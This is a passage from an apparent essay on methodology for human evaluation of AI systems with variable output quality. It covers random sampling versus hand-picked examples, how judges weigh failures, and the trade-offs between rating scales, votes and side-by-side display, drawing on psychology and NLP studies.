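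With 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect, as Swoopes and colleagues acknowledge. In interviews, some participants did say the extra answers changed their view. One was inclined to trust a single answer but concluded from ten conflicting ones that the system had "no idea what it's talking about". Others took the variety as a sign of knowledge or found it lifelike, so showing people variation doesn't ensure that they read it as unreliability.

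Agreement among answers can also mislead. One question was a puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. Eight of the ten answers in a set that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family, so a user who went with the majority would have been wrong.

Stronger evidence comes from *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025), which studied 15 blind or low-vision people who used AI-generated image descriptions and could not check them by looking. For each of nine images, participants had up to four minutes to point out unreliable claims. They worked from a single description, a list of nine, or a summary that merged the nine and marked where the descriptions differed. Each participant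 used each format for three images.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Correct flags, all participants | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms, all participants | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants found several times as many real problems when they could compare descriptions. False alarms rose too, but no faster than correct flags, and they made up a smaller share of the total with the merged summary. Some of the increase must come from nine descriptions containing more claims, and so more mistakes, than one. The table leaves out matters of opinion and irrelevant comments.

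When participants had nine descriptions, inconsistency was the reason for about 95% of their flags. This explains some of the false alarms. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the descriptions mentioned it. Participants who rely on inconsistency would also miss an error that all nine descriptions shared.

Three models each produced three of the nine descriptions, so participants saw differences between models as well as run-to-run variability. The study therefore doesn't show how well nine outputs from one system would reveal its faults. But 13 of the 15 participants said the list held too much information, which is a particular problem with a screen reader because the user has to hear the descriptions one after another and remember them.

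Sighted judges face a milder version of the same problem. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) built GROVE, a tool that merges many texts into one graph. Shared wording forms a single path, which splits where the texts differ. Thirteen researchers they interviewed beforehand often sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt, but found long lists overwhelming. Reif and colleagues then compared the graph with a plain list in three online studies, using short descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game.

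The better display depended on the task. In the first study, 47 participants judged which of two sets of outputs was more varied, and accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the graph. In the second, 44 participants answered detailed questions about 20 outputs from one prompt, such as which name appeared most often, and accuracy was 6 points higher with the list. In the third, 40 participants looked for specific differences between two sets of 20 outputs, and accuracy was 10 points higher with the list. Many people did not finish both halves of the first two studies, so those comparisons include 36 and 26 participants.

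None of the tasks involved choosing the better set. But most judgments of quality depend on details such as an invented source or a broken plot, and the results suggest that judges should read the actual outputs when such details matter. A graph or summary is more useful for showing an evaluator how varied a large set is and which outputs to read closely.

### Hand-picked examples and regenerated answers

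The calculations so far assume that judges see a random sample, which product announcements rarely provide. Suppose a company tries each of five prompts three times with the erratic system and publishes the best answer to each. The five examples have a 96% chance of containing no failures, compared with 33% for five random outputs. Readers who compare them with five outputs from the steady system will almost always see five 7s against five 6s, and more examples chosen the same way will only strengthen the impression that the erratic system is better.

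Critics can distort a sample in the other direction by posting only the worst output. If a system fails 5% of the time, someone who generates 20 outputs has a 64% chance of getting at least one failure. The failure is real, but readers who don't see the other 19 outputs can't tell whether it is common.

Showing judges a selected sample is fair if the selection matches how people will use the system. For example, a best-of-three comparison suits a novelist who keeps one of every three openings the system writes. If a product drafts several answers internally and shows the user only one, that selection is part of the system, and the evaluator should leave it in place. The comparison is unfair if the person preparing it selects outputs in a way that users won't.

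Regenerating an answer is a less obvious form of selection. If many people use the erratic system and each asks again after every failure until they get a good answer, they all end with a 7. The share of good answers each person receives, averaged across people, is 89%, although the system succeeds only 80% of the time. Pooling everyone's outputs, including the discarded ones, gives the correct 80%. A judge who gives only a favored system a second chance after a failure distorts the comparison more, because that system's visible failure rate falls from 20% to 4%.

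People do stop early in practice. Reif and colleagues cite a study in which Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched people write prompts. The participants "over-generalized from single data points", either stopping once the desired behavior had appeared or dropping a promising prompt after one failure. If a prompt works 80% of the time, one in five people with the second habit would drop it after the first attempt.

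None of the experiments described here compared hand-picked examples with random ones, so we don't know how much judges allow for selection when they know about it. The arithmetic is still reason enough to avoid hand-picking. Even a judge who suspects it can't correct for it without knowing how many outputs the presenter discarded.

### A procedure for drawing and showing outputs

1. Draw prompts at random from requests like those the systems will receive in use, and fix the number of outputs before generating any. Use one output per prompt for an overall comparison. Add repeated outputs for some prompts if it matters whether a system can repeat a success.

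2. Generate the outputs with the settings that users will have, starting a new session each time. Keep refusals, error messages and unfinished answers, because users will get those too. Replace an output only if the fault lay outside the system, such as a failure of the evaluator's own network, and keep a record of each replacement.

3. Show each judge at least four outputs from each system, and preferably five or more, on the same prompts for both. If the outputs are too long for that, treat the result as a comparison of individual outputs and don't ask the judge which system is better.

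4. Give different judges different outputs. If all of them see the same five, adding judges will not reveal anything new about the systems.

5. Hide the systems' names but keep the labels consistent, so that judges know which outputs belong together. Vary which system comes first from judge to judge, and explain that the outputs are random draws and that another draw could look different.

6. Ask for the whole-system judgment after the judge has read everything, without letting anyone stop early, regenerate an answer or request more.

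7. Check all of the outputs for serious faults and report the count separately. In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, the gamble with a rare large loss attracted half as many people when they knew the odds as when they had only sampled.

Suppose an evaluator uses 20 judges to compare the erratic and steady systems. The evaluator draws 100 prompts, generates one output per system for each, and divides the prompts among the judges, five each. The erratic system will fail on about 20 of the 100 prompts. About seven judges will see no failure, eight will see one, and five will see two or more. If all 20 judges saw the same five prompts instead, there would be a 33% chance that none of them saw a failure.

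If a system has a fault that appears in 5% of its outputs, the 100 outputs will almost certainly (99.4%) include at least one example, but only four or five of the 20 judges are likely to see one. The other judges can learn about the fault only from the evaluator's count.

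## How judges weigh good and bad outputs

Two judges can read the same outputs and still disagree about which system is better, because each has to combine several uneven results into one verdict. Suppose both read five outputs from each system. The erratic system's outputs were four 7s and one 0, the most likely mix, and the steady system's were five 6s. The table shows the verdicts that different ways of combining these scores produce.

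| How the judge combines the scores | Erratic system | Steady system | Preferred system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5.6 | 6 | Steady |
| Average, with a failure counting half | 6.2 | 6 | Erratic |
| Average, with a failure counting double | 4.7 | 6 | Steady |
| Most common score | 7 | 6 | Erratic |
| Number of paired comparisons won | 4 | 1 | Erratic |

The erratic system has the higher weighted average if a failure counts less than two-thirds as much as a good output. Psychologists have studied how people combine uneven results, but mostly with numbers, forecasts and workers' performance. Their findings suggest which way a judge of AI outputs might lean, but are a poor guide to how strongly.

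### Ignoring variability

Some judges seem not to consider variability at all. In *Distribution neglect in performance evaluations*, Awtrey, Thornley and colleagues (2021) looked for this in five studies, some in the laboratory and one with archival data. They define "distribution neglect" as failing to consider how much results vary and whether they are skewed (lopsided). The erratic system's results are skewed because most lie a little above its average and a few lie far below it.

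In one of the studies, participants explained why one group had more top achievers than another. They overwhelmingly assumed that the first group was better on average, not that its members varied more, even when the researchers gave them the complete distribution and summary statistics.

One system can produce more outstanding outputs than another just because its quality varies more. Suppose two systems both have an average quality of 5, and their scores follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. The steadier system scores above 8 in about 0.13% of its outputs, and the other does so in 2.3%. If people use both equally and share only outputs that score above 8, 94% of what they share will come from the more variable system. Anyone who attributes this to average quality will conclude that the more variable system is better. They would conclude the same even if its average were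 only 4.5, because it would still produce about seven times as many outputs above 8 as the steadier one.

A judge who ignores variability and compares only averages prefers the steady system. That choice is right for someone who uses one output without checking it, but wrong for the novelist who keeps the best of three. A firm that would lose its client over a single output scoring zero would also see little difference between the two systems if it compared only their averages.

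A judge who ignores the distribution might also sum up a system by its most common kind of output instead of its average. People often do this when they have to predict a single result. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, showed 250 people a chart of 437 customer ratings for a USB charger. The average was 3.9 stars and the most common rating was 5. When asked to predict the next rating, 63% answered within half a star of 5.

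The participants were not simply confused about averages. Dietvorst also asked them for the average, and excluding those who got it wrong made little difference. Those who did best on a short arithmetic test were more likely than the others to predict the most common rating.

People like these would probably expect a 7 from the erratic system. That is a sensible guess about one output, because 7 is the most likely score. It misleads them only when they treat the 7 as a description of the whole system and compare it with the steady system's 6.

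### Preferring a chance of being exactly right

Dietvorst explains these predictions by diminishing sensitivity to error. The first unit of error bothers people most, and each further unit bothers them less. If e is the distance between a forecast and the true value, we can write the penalty that a person attaches to an error as

P(e) = e^α

With α = 1, an error of 4 is four times as bad as an error of 1. With α = 2, which gives the squared error that many statistical models minimize, it is 16 times as bad. When α is between 0 and 1, sensitivity diminishes as errors grow, so at α = 0.5 an error of 4 is only twice as bad as an error of 1.

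Two forecasters can have the same average error even if one is always off by 1 and the other is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the rest.

| α | Always off by 1 | Exact half the time, otherwise off by 2 | Preferred forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 × 2² = 2 | Always off by 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × √2 = 0.71 | Sometimes exact |

#### How people rate errors

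Dietvorst asked participants to imagine predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots, then to rate on a nine-point scale how happy they would be with errors from 0 to 5. Among the 193 who passed a comprehension check, average happiness fell by 2.52 points between a perfect prediction and an error of 1. It fell by a further 1.05, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.51 points as the error rose from 1 to 5. If the drop in happiness measures the penalty, a penalty proportional to the error raised to the power of about 0.46 fits these figures closely.

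The exponent depends on the task. When participants rated how a man named Jim would feel after betting on the roll of a die, the first unit of error lowered the rating by 5.37 points, and no later unit lowered it by more than 0.19. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.07, which is close to treating all wrong predictions as equally bad. Most people would see a bet on a die that way, so the difference between the tasks is not surprising.

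#### Which forecasting models people choose

Dietvorst then ran three experiments, each with about 500 participants, in which people chose between two forecasting models. Participants saw nine or ten rounds of predictions from both models, along with the correct answers, and then picked one model to determine their bonus.

| Sometimes exact model | Other model | Average error of each | Chose the sometimes exact model |
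|---|---|---|---|
| Exact in 8 rounds of 9, off by 9 in the other | Off by 1 in 8 rounds, by 8 in the other | 1.0 and 1.8 | 87% |
| Exact in 6 rounds of 9, otherwise off by 3, 7 or 11 | Never exact, off by 1 to 7 | 2.3 and 3.2 | 87% |
| Exact in 2 rounds of 10, otherwise off by 4 or 8 | Always off by 1 | 4.8 and 1.0 | 8% |

In the second experiment, the bonus shrank with the square of the error, so the more popular model cost its users about six cents out of an expected $1.07. People evidently do not weight large errors as heavily as squaring does.

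But in all three experiments, most participants chose the model with the smaller average error. Someone with constant sensitivity (α = 1) would have done the same, so these results don't establish that sensitivity diminishes. The third experiment does rule out extremely diminished sensitivity, because a person would need an exponent α below about 0.13 to prefer the model that was exact in two rounds and far off in eight, and hardly anyone preferred it.

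A fourth experiment is a better test because the two models it compared had the same average error. About 500 people spent 20 rounds predicting the output of a "number machine". After each prediction, they saw the correct answer and a statistical model's prediction. For half of the participants, the model was always off by 1. For the other half, it was equally likely to be exact or off by 2. Participants then chose whether their own next prediction or the model's would determine their bonus. Of those whose model was always off by 1, 36% chose the model, compared with 51% of those whose model was sometimes exact.

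Participants' own predictions were off by 1.77 on average, so people who turned down either model usually lost money. The two models had the same average error, but the more variable one, which was sometimes exactly right, was more popular by 15 percentage points. Almost half of the people offered it still declined it.

The result agrees with earlier work. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found that people prefer methods with more variable performance, all else being equal. Their nine studies had 4,820 participants in total. In one experiment, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where both worked, participants would pay more to upgrade to a model with better odds of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings.

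Dietvorst and Bharti also varied how predictable the task was. As it became less predictable, more people relied on their own forecasts instead of an algorithm's. This was true even of people who recognized that the algorithm was better on average. They believed their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect. If people judge AI outputs the same way, the erratic system may benefit most on difficult prompts, where a steady system rarely produces anything outstanding.

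#### What counts as a perfect output

Unlike a forecast, a text has no true value against which to measure its quality. The predictions of diminishing sensitivity for the erratic and steady systems therefore depend on what the judge considers a perfect answer.

Suppose a 7 is as good as the task allows, as with a short program that either works or doesn't. The erratic system is right 80% of the time and off by 7 otherwise, while the steady system is always off by 1. With an exponent of 0.46, the average penalty is 0.2 × 7^0.46 = 0.49 for the erratic system and 1 for the steady one. The judge would prefer the erratic system at any exponent below 0.83, so even a slight tendency to discount large errors is enough to produce this preference.

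If the judge's target is instead 10, the erratic system is off by 3 or by 10, and the steady system by 4. The penalties are almost tied, at 1.90 for the erratic system and 1.89 for the steady one, and the erratic system wins only if the exponent is below about 0.37. Neither system reaches the target, so the erratic one gets no credit for being exactly right.

The same judge could thus reach different verdicts on a bug fix and a short story that have the same scores. This is only a prediction, since Dietvorst's participants evaluated numbers. It suggests that evaluators should show judges what an excellent answer looks like before they start, so that they all use the same standard.

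Dietvorst suggests several possible causes of diminishing sensitivity. One is that people may remember results as "right", "close" or "way off" and forget the details. Judges of AI outputs could then miss a difference that matters. If the erratic system's failures scored 3 instead of 0, its average would be 6.2, above the steady system's. A judge who remembers only "four good, one bad" cannot tell this milder version from the original, whose average is below the steady system's.

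### Counting wins instead of adding up quality

When outputs appear in pairs, how often each system wins can also sway judges. In *Salience driven value integration explains decision biases and preference reversal*, Tsetsos, Chater and Usher (2012) studied how people combine values by asking them to choose between streams of numbers shown in quick succession. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) used bars of different heights instead of numbers.

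In each trial of their first experiment, 28 people watched nine pairs of bars, shown side by side at 0.4 seconds per pair. They then chose the side they thought had the greater average height, and were paid more for greater accuracy. In some trials, the two averages were equal but one side had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. Participants chose that side 61% to 63% of the time.

Raising the average height on either side made participants more likely to choose that side, even if it won fewer pairs, so they weren't merely counting wins. But they were more accurate when the better side also won more often.

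#### Discounting the loser of each pair

Tsetsos and colleagues explain this with a model they call selective integration. A person adds up the values on each side, but the lower value in each pair counts for only a fraction, 1 − w, of its size. If w is 0, the person compares true averages. As w grows, the number of pairs won matters more.

In the running example, a little discounting is enough to change the verdict. The erratic system wins four of the five pairs by 7 to 6 and loses the other by 0 to 6.

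- The erratic system's total is 4 × 7 = 28. Its only losing output is a 0, so discounting takes nothing away.
- The steady system's total is 4 × 6 × (1 − w) + 6 = 30 − 24w.

The erratic system leads when 28 exceeds 30 − 24w, or when w is greater than 1/12 (about 8%). A judge who gives the worse output in each pair 10% less credit than it deserves will therefore prefer the erratic system. The threshold is the same for 500 pairs with the same proportions. Showing judges more outputs helps them see how often a system fails, but it doesn't correct how they weigh those outputs.

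The model also predicts a preference for the more variable of two streams, even if each wins equally often. Suppose one system scores 9 and then 1, while the other scores 5 both times. With w = 0.2, the first gets 9 + 0.8 = 9.8 and the second gets 4 + 5 = 9, because discounting the 1 removes only 0.2 points while discounting a 5 removes a full point. In the experiment, participants were 23 percentage points more accurate when the side with the higher average was also the more variable one. Simply counting wins would not produce this pattern, which is the main argument for selective integration over that simpler rule.

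#### Preferences that go in a circle

Discounting the loser can even make a person's preferences inconsistent. Suppose three systems answer three prompts:

| System | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose AI systems A, B and C answer the same three prompts and are equally good on average, but A beats B on two prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A judge who gives less weight to the worse output on each prompt will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Tsetsos and colleagues tested for such circular preferences by showing participants bars that represented the qualities of job candidates, three per candidate, and repeating the same comparisons many times. Of the 21 participants, 11 had statistically significant circular preferences.

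This violates transitivity, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It also means that when three systems have different strengths, the winner can depend on which two the evaluator compares.

#### Why more time may not help

When Tsetsos and colleagues slowed the display to one pair of bars per second, people preferred the frequent winner about as much as before. This suggests that the preference isn't just a shortcut people take when bars flash past too quickly to follow. Lengthening the sequence from six pairs to 12 made the preference stronger. But reading two essays takes minutes, so judges of text may behave differently from people watching bars.

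Tsetsos and colleagues argue that discounting the loser can be useful. Their simulations include "late" noise, random errors that arise after a person has perceived the values and is combining them. Ignoring part of each losing value loses information, but it can also widen the gap between the two totals, so that these errors are less likely to reverse the choice. With enough late noise, the simulated person chose correctly more often with some discounting than with none. Participants whose choices showed more late noise also discounted more.

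If this account is correct, telling judges to weigh every output equally could make some of them less accurate, because they would still add up the values imperfectly. A more promising approach is to reduce the burden on judges by having them write down a score for each output as they read it and letting a computer calculate the average.

### Giving failures less weight or more

Judges may give an unusual result too little or too much weight, whether or not they compare outputs in pairs. Experiments with materials other than AI outputs have found both errors.

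In 2011, Vincent de Gardelle and Christopher Summerfield asked people to judge the average color or shape of a group of eight items. Items that were very different from the rest had less influence on the answer than those near the middle. This is called robust averaging, after the statistical term for methods that limit the influence of outliers. A judge who treated the erratic system's zero this way would dismiss it as a fluke. That would be reasonable if the fault lay outside the system, such as in the evaluator's network, but failures in a fifth of all outputs are part of how the system performs.

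In 2014, Elliot Ludvig, Christopher Madan and Marcia Spetch found the opposite tendency in people who learned about gambles by choosing them repeatedly and seeing the results. These participants took more risks when they could win than when they could lose, as if they gave the largest win and the largest loss in the experiment more weight than other outcomes.

This tendency might have no effect when a judge compares only the erratic and steady systems. Both of the erratic system's scores are extremes, since 7 is the best the judge has seen and 0 the worst. If both count double, its average is still 5.6. Suppose the session also includes a third system that sometimes scores 9. The 7s are then no longer extreme but the zeros still are, so counting only the zeros double lowers the erratic system's average to 4.7. Adding another system to the test could therefore lower judges' ratings of the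 erratic system, even if the erratic system's outputs stayed the same.

Judges can weigh only the failures they notice. A crash is easy to notice, but an answer with an invented source may read as well as the others. If the judge also gives that answer a 7, the erratic system's average rises to 7 and it beats the steady system under every rule in the first table. Evaluators should check facts and run code before the judges see the outputs, and tell the judges what they found.

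#### Judging a choice by how it turned out

People also judge decisions by their results, even when they know the odds the decision-maker faced. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey called this outcome bias in a 1988 study. They told participants about decisions such as a surgeon's choice to perform a risky operation, and how each one turned out. Participants rated the same decision as better when the patient survived than when he died.

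Suppose a manager must choose a system to write one answer that nobody will check. The steady system has the higher average and is the better choice if the scores reflect the answer's value to the company. But the erratic system scores a 7 four times out of five, and colleagues who see only that answer will praise the manager's decision because a 7 looks better than the steady system's 6.

A single result is still useful evidence when the failure rate is unknown. Someone who has seen five good answers from a new system should think less of it after a sixth that is useless. But if an evaluator has already tested the system 1,000 times and found that it fails in 20% of cases, another failure should barely change the company's estimate of that rate, even if it happens in front of an important client and however much harm it does.

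### How the question and the display affect the verdict

The same person can weigh good and bad results differently depending on what an evaluator asks. *Evaluation Scale or Output Format* describes the classic example, a choice between a gamble with a 28 in 36 chance of winning $10 and one with a 3 in 36 chance of winning $100. On average, the gambles pay $7.78 and $8.33. Most people choose the first, which they are likely to win. But when they set a price for each gamble, most ask more for the second. According to *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, such reversals can occur in more than half of cases when researchers design the gambles to provoke them.

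An image generator that occasionally produces something spectacular resembles the second gamble. People might say they prefer a more dependable generator and yet put a higher value on the less dependable one. Votes and ratings may not differ in the same way as choices and prices, because a score from 0 to 10 isn't a sum of money. But evaluators should not treat choosing between two systems and valuing each one separately as interchangeable.

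#### Asking which system to keep and which to drop

How the question is framed can matter too. *The influence of attention on value integration* summarizes a model, proposed by Tsetsos, Chater and Usher, in which people give extra weight to the higher or the lower values in a stream depending on the framing. For example, a person might favor a volatile stock when buying and also be quicker to get rid of it when selling.

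Asking "Which system would you keep?" may therefore draw judges' attention to the erratic system's 7s, while asking "Which would you drop?" may draw it to the zeros. The erratic system averages 6.2 if a judge counts the 7s double, so the judge keeps it, but 4.7 if the judge counts the zeros double, so the judge drops it. Putting each question to a random half of the judges would show whether the wording matters. If the erratic system wins under the first question and loses under the second, the evaluator should report both results instead of averaging them into a tie.

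#### Showing outputs side by side or one after another

When judges see two outputs side by side, they can easily tell which is better, which makes it easy to discount the worse one. An evaluator can avoid this by showing all of one system's outputs before any of the other's. But then judges have to remember more, and the order of the outputs becomes important. In the model of Tsetsos, Chater and Usher, earlier values fade, so later ones count for more (recency).

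Suppose that each time a judge reads a new output, the weight of every earlier one falls by 20%. The steady system's average is 6 in any order. The erratic system's average depends on where its one failure appears among five outputs:

| Position of the failure | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic system's weighted average | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

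This judge prefers the erratic system only if the failure comes first. The erratic system wins all the votes if every judge sees the outputs in that order, but about a fifth if the evaluator shuffles the order for each judge.

A bad ending might count against a system even when judges remember the earlier outputs. *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes* distinguishes fading memory from a decision bias, in which people penalize an option for ending badly, possibly even when they know that the evidence as a whole favors it. Random errors of perception help the better option as often as they hurt it, so they don't create a consistent preference for the worse one. Keeping all the outputs on the screen should help judges who forget the early ones, but it may do less for those who remember everything and still dislike how the series ended. Shuffling the order protects the comparison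 in both cases, because the failure then comes last for only some of the judges.

#### Asking for quality or for mistakes

Judges may also reward or punish variability depending on what they are looking for. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants searching image descriptions for unreliable claims treated visible variation as a warning, rating the descriptions much less reliable when a summary marked the differences between them.

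Dietvorst's participants, who wanted a good forecast, were more willing to accept a variable model if it was sometimes exactly right. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the goal alone explains the contrast. But an evaluator can test the effect of the goal by giving two groups of judges the same outputs and different instructions. One group could choose a system for writing first drafts, which a person will correct, and the other a system for sending answers straight to customers. If the judges understand the difference, the second group should favor the steady system more often. If both groups vote the same way, they are probably following a habitual rule rather than considering the use. In that case, the evaluator should calculate the result for each use from scores of the individual outputs.

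## Choosing between votes, ratings and judgments of whole systems

An evaluator who wants to calculate results for different uses needs a score for every output. Scores also let the evaluator count the failures and see how bad they were. The evaluator could instead ask judges which of two outputs is better, which they often find easier, or which system is better overall. The evaluator learns less about variability from these answers, because a vote records only which output won and a whole-system judgment records only the judge's conclusion.

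### How rating scales distort differences

Many evaluators ask for ratings from 1 to 5, and rounding to whole numbers can put the worse system ahead. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider a judge who perceives quality precisely but always rounds up. If one system's outputs are always worth 3.1, this judge gives all of them a 4. If half of another system's outputs are worth 3 and half are worth 4, they average 3.5 in both value and rating. The second system is better by 0.4 points but scores half a point lower.

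Such a reversal occurs when the true gap between two systems is smaller than the difference in how much they gain from rounding. Here the first system gains 0.9 points per output and the second gains nothing. This difference can't exceed one point, so rounding can reverse only close comparisons.

Rounding to the nearest whole number doesn't solve the problem. A system whose outputs are always worth 3.4 would get a 3 every time. One whose outputs are worth 2.6 half the time and 3.6 the other half has a lower average, 3.1, but would get an average rating of 3.5.

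Rounding error especially affects steady systems, because it is the same for every output and a larger sample won't average it out. Suppose a judge converts the 0–10 scores in the running example to five stars by halving them and rounding up, with a minimum of one star. The erratic system gets four stars for a 7 and one star for a 0, an average of 3.4. The steady system always gets three stars, so it loses by 0.4 stars even though it is the better system.

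Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, such as 0 to 100, because they make rounding errors negligible. They also warn that judges may not see the steps on a short scale as equal. For example, going from 1 to 2 might seem a bigger improvement than going from 2 to 3. They cite a survey of 38 papers that used such scales, in which 31 treated the steps as equal and only one justified doing so.

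#### Combining ratings from different judges

Suppose three judges rate systems A and B out of 100. The first judge uses the whole scale and gives A 60 and B 45. The other two rarely go below 80, and each gives A 82 and B 88. A has the higher average, 74.7 to 73.7, although two of the three judges prefer B. That would be reasonable if the first judge's preference were much stronger than the others', but this judge may just use more of the scale.

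Building on work by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that scores can be averaged across judges only if the judges agree on the best and worst possible outputs and on the score each should get. For a translation, an evaluator can show every judge a correct version and a useless one. This is much harder for a story, because excellent stories have little in common.

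Some evaluators instead standardize the ratings afterwards, subtracting each judge's average and dividing by that judge's standard deviation. This can reverse the ranking when failures are occasional. Suppose each judge rates five outputs from the erratic system and five from the steady one. A judge who sees no failure gives five 7s and five 6s, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the erratic system's one-point lead becomes a lead of two standard deviations. For a judge who sees one failure, the standard deviation is 2, so the steady system's lead of 0.4 points becomes 0.2 standard deviations. Averaged over many judges, the steady system correctly leads by 0.4 points in the original ratings, but the erratic system leads by 0.36 standard deviations in the standardized ones.

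### What votes gain and lose

Judges can vote without agreeing on a scale, which may explain why their votes tend to be more consistent than their ratings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by both methods, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The researchers used each expert's votes to produce one ranking and the same expert's ratings to produce another, then measured how well the experts' rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.795 for votes and 0.697 for ratings.

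The votes took far more work, since for each quality, such as composition, an expert cast 612 votes but gave only 50 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that votes still did better with equal numbers of judgments. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) also concludes that comparisons are more efficient than ratings on a scale with few steps for producing a fine-grained ranking.

Votes alone can't show how good anything is. Zhao and colleagues converted their votes into scores from 1 to 5, using paintings that the experts had rated alike as reference points. Two methods of conversion gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average with these reference points and 0.28 without them. An evaluator of AI systems could similarly use votes for the order and a few agreed ratings for the scale. Each painting stays the same, though, so the study doesn't show how well this works for systems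 whose outputs vary.

Votes also don't measure how bad a failure is. If the erratic system's failures scored 5 instead of 0, its average would rise from 5.6 to 6.6, but it would win and lose the same votes against the steady system.

A graded vote retains some of this information. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) gives model judges five options, ranging from "significantly better" for one output to "significantly better" for the other, with a tie in the middle. The evaluator must then decide how many points each option is worth. Suppose a judge calls a 7 slightly better than a 6, and a 6 significantly better than a 0. If a slight win counts 1 point and a significant win counts 2, the erratic system still leads, averaging 0.8 points per vote to the steady system's 0.4. The steady system leads only if a significant win counts more than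 four times as much as a slight one.

### How often ratings and votes disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate votes on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. They compared the ratings with the votes for 500 pairs of answers judged by people, treating the higher-rated answer as the winner. The ratings and votes disagreed for about 59% of the pairs.

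Most of these disagreements were mild, with one method producing a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). The two methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where both picked a winner. Some of this must be ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's votes with the majority of three others, agreement was only 62.7%, counting a tie on just one side as half agreement.

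The choice of method also affected how systems compared. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on ratings and another on votes, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 instructions. People then compared the picks with an older OpenAI model's answers. By votes, the vote-trained scorer's picks won 45.1% of comparisons and the rating-trained scorer's won 39.2%. By ratings, the rating-trained scorer's picks were 0.7 points ahead. That small lead could easily be chance, so the result is better evidence that a clear lead in votes can disappear in ratings than that the order reverses.

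A judge can rate the same answer differently on two occasions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 such cases in a set of human ratings of language models. It attributed 25 of them to "non-attitudes", where the content gave people no plausible basis for a stable preference. Another 14 involved answers that people could reasonably judge by conflicting standards. Letting judges answer "no preference" may avoid some of this noise.

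Ratings and votes agree better when many of them are combined. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores for texts in one dataset correlated at 0.85 with Bradley–Terry scores based on people's votes. The choice of format therefore matters most when there are few judgments or the systems are close in quality.

### Judging outputs alone or side by side

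Voters also usually see two outputs together, while raters may see only one. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, called these joint and separate evaluation, and showed that switching between them can reverse people's preferences even when the question stays the same.

In one experiment, 112 students said what salary they would offer a programmer who would work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

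| | 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | 10 programs, grade average 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students saw only one | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Students knew what a good grade was, but not whether 70 programs was a lot. Those who saw one candidate therefore relied mainly on grades, while those who saw both could tell that one had far more experience. Similarly, someone who reads one AI summary of a long report can see whether it is well written but may not notice a missing point until a second summary includes it.

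People can judge an option without seeing the alternatives if they know the range of quality available. In another experiment, 202 students priced CD players that differed in capacity and in sound distortion, an unfamiliar measure. Their preference reversed between joint and separate evaluation unless Hsee told them the best and worst distortion figures on the market. This is another reason to show raters examples of very good and very bad outputs before they start.

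#### A few broken pieces

*Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) describes an experiment that resembles comparing a steady system with an erratic one. Students priced one or both of two dinnerware sets. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces. The larger had the same 24 plus 16 more, seven intact and nine broken. Students who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one, $32.03 against $29.70. Those who saw only one set offered less for the larger, $23.25 against $32.69.

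Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated this study and two others from *Less Is Better*. According to a conference summary, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), the preference for the lesser option in separate evaluation replicated in all three, with 403 participants. Evidence for the opposite preference in joint evaluation was weaker.

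If people judge AI systems the same way, visible failures may lower a system's rating more when judges see its outputs without another system's for comparison. But a low rating for a system that sometimes fails may be justified, because a false answer can do harm, whereas people can throw away a broken plate.

With gambles, by contrast, Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien found in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004) that people preferred high-variance gambles when they evaluated each one separately and low-variance gambles when they saw them in pairs, whether they chose a gamble or set a price for it. But in experiments by Tsetsos and colleagues, people who watched pairs of bars favored the more variable side. The evidence therefore doesn't show that either separate or paired display consistently favors steady systems.

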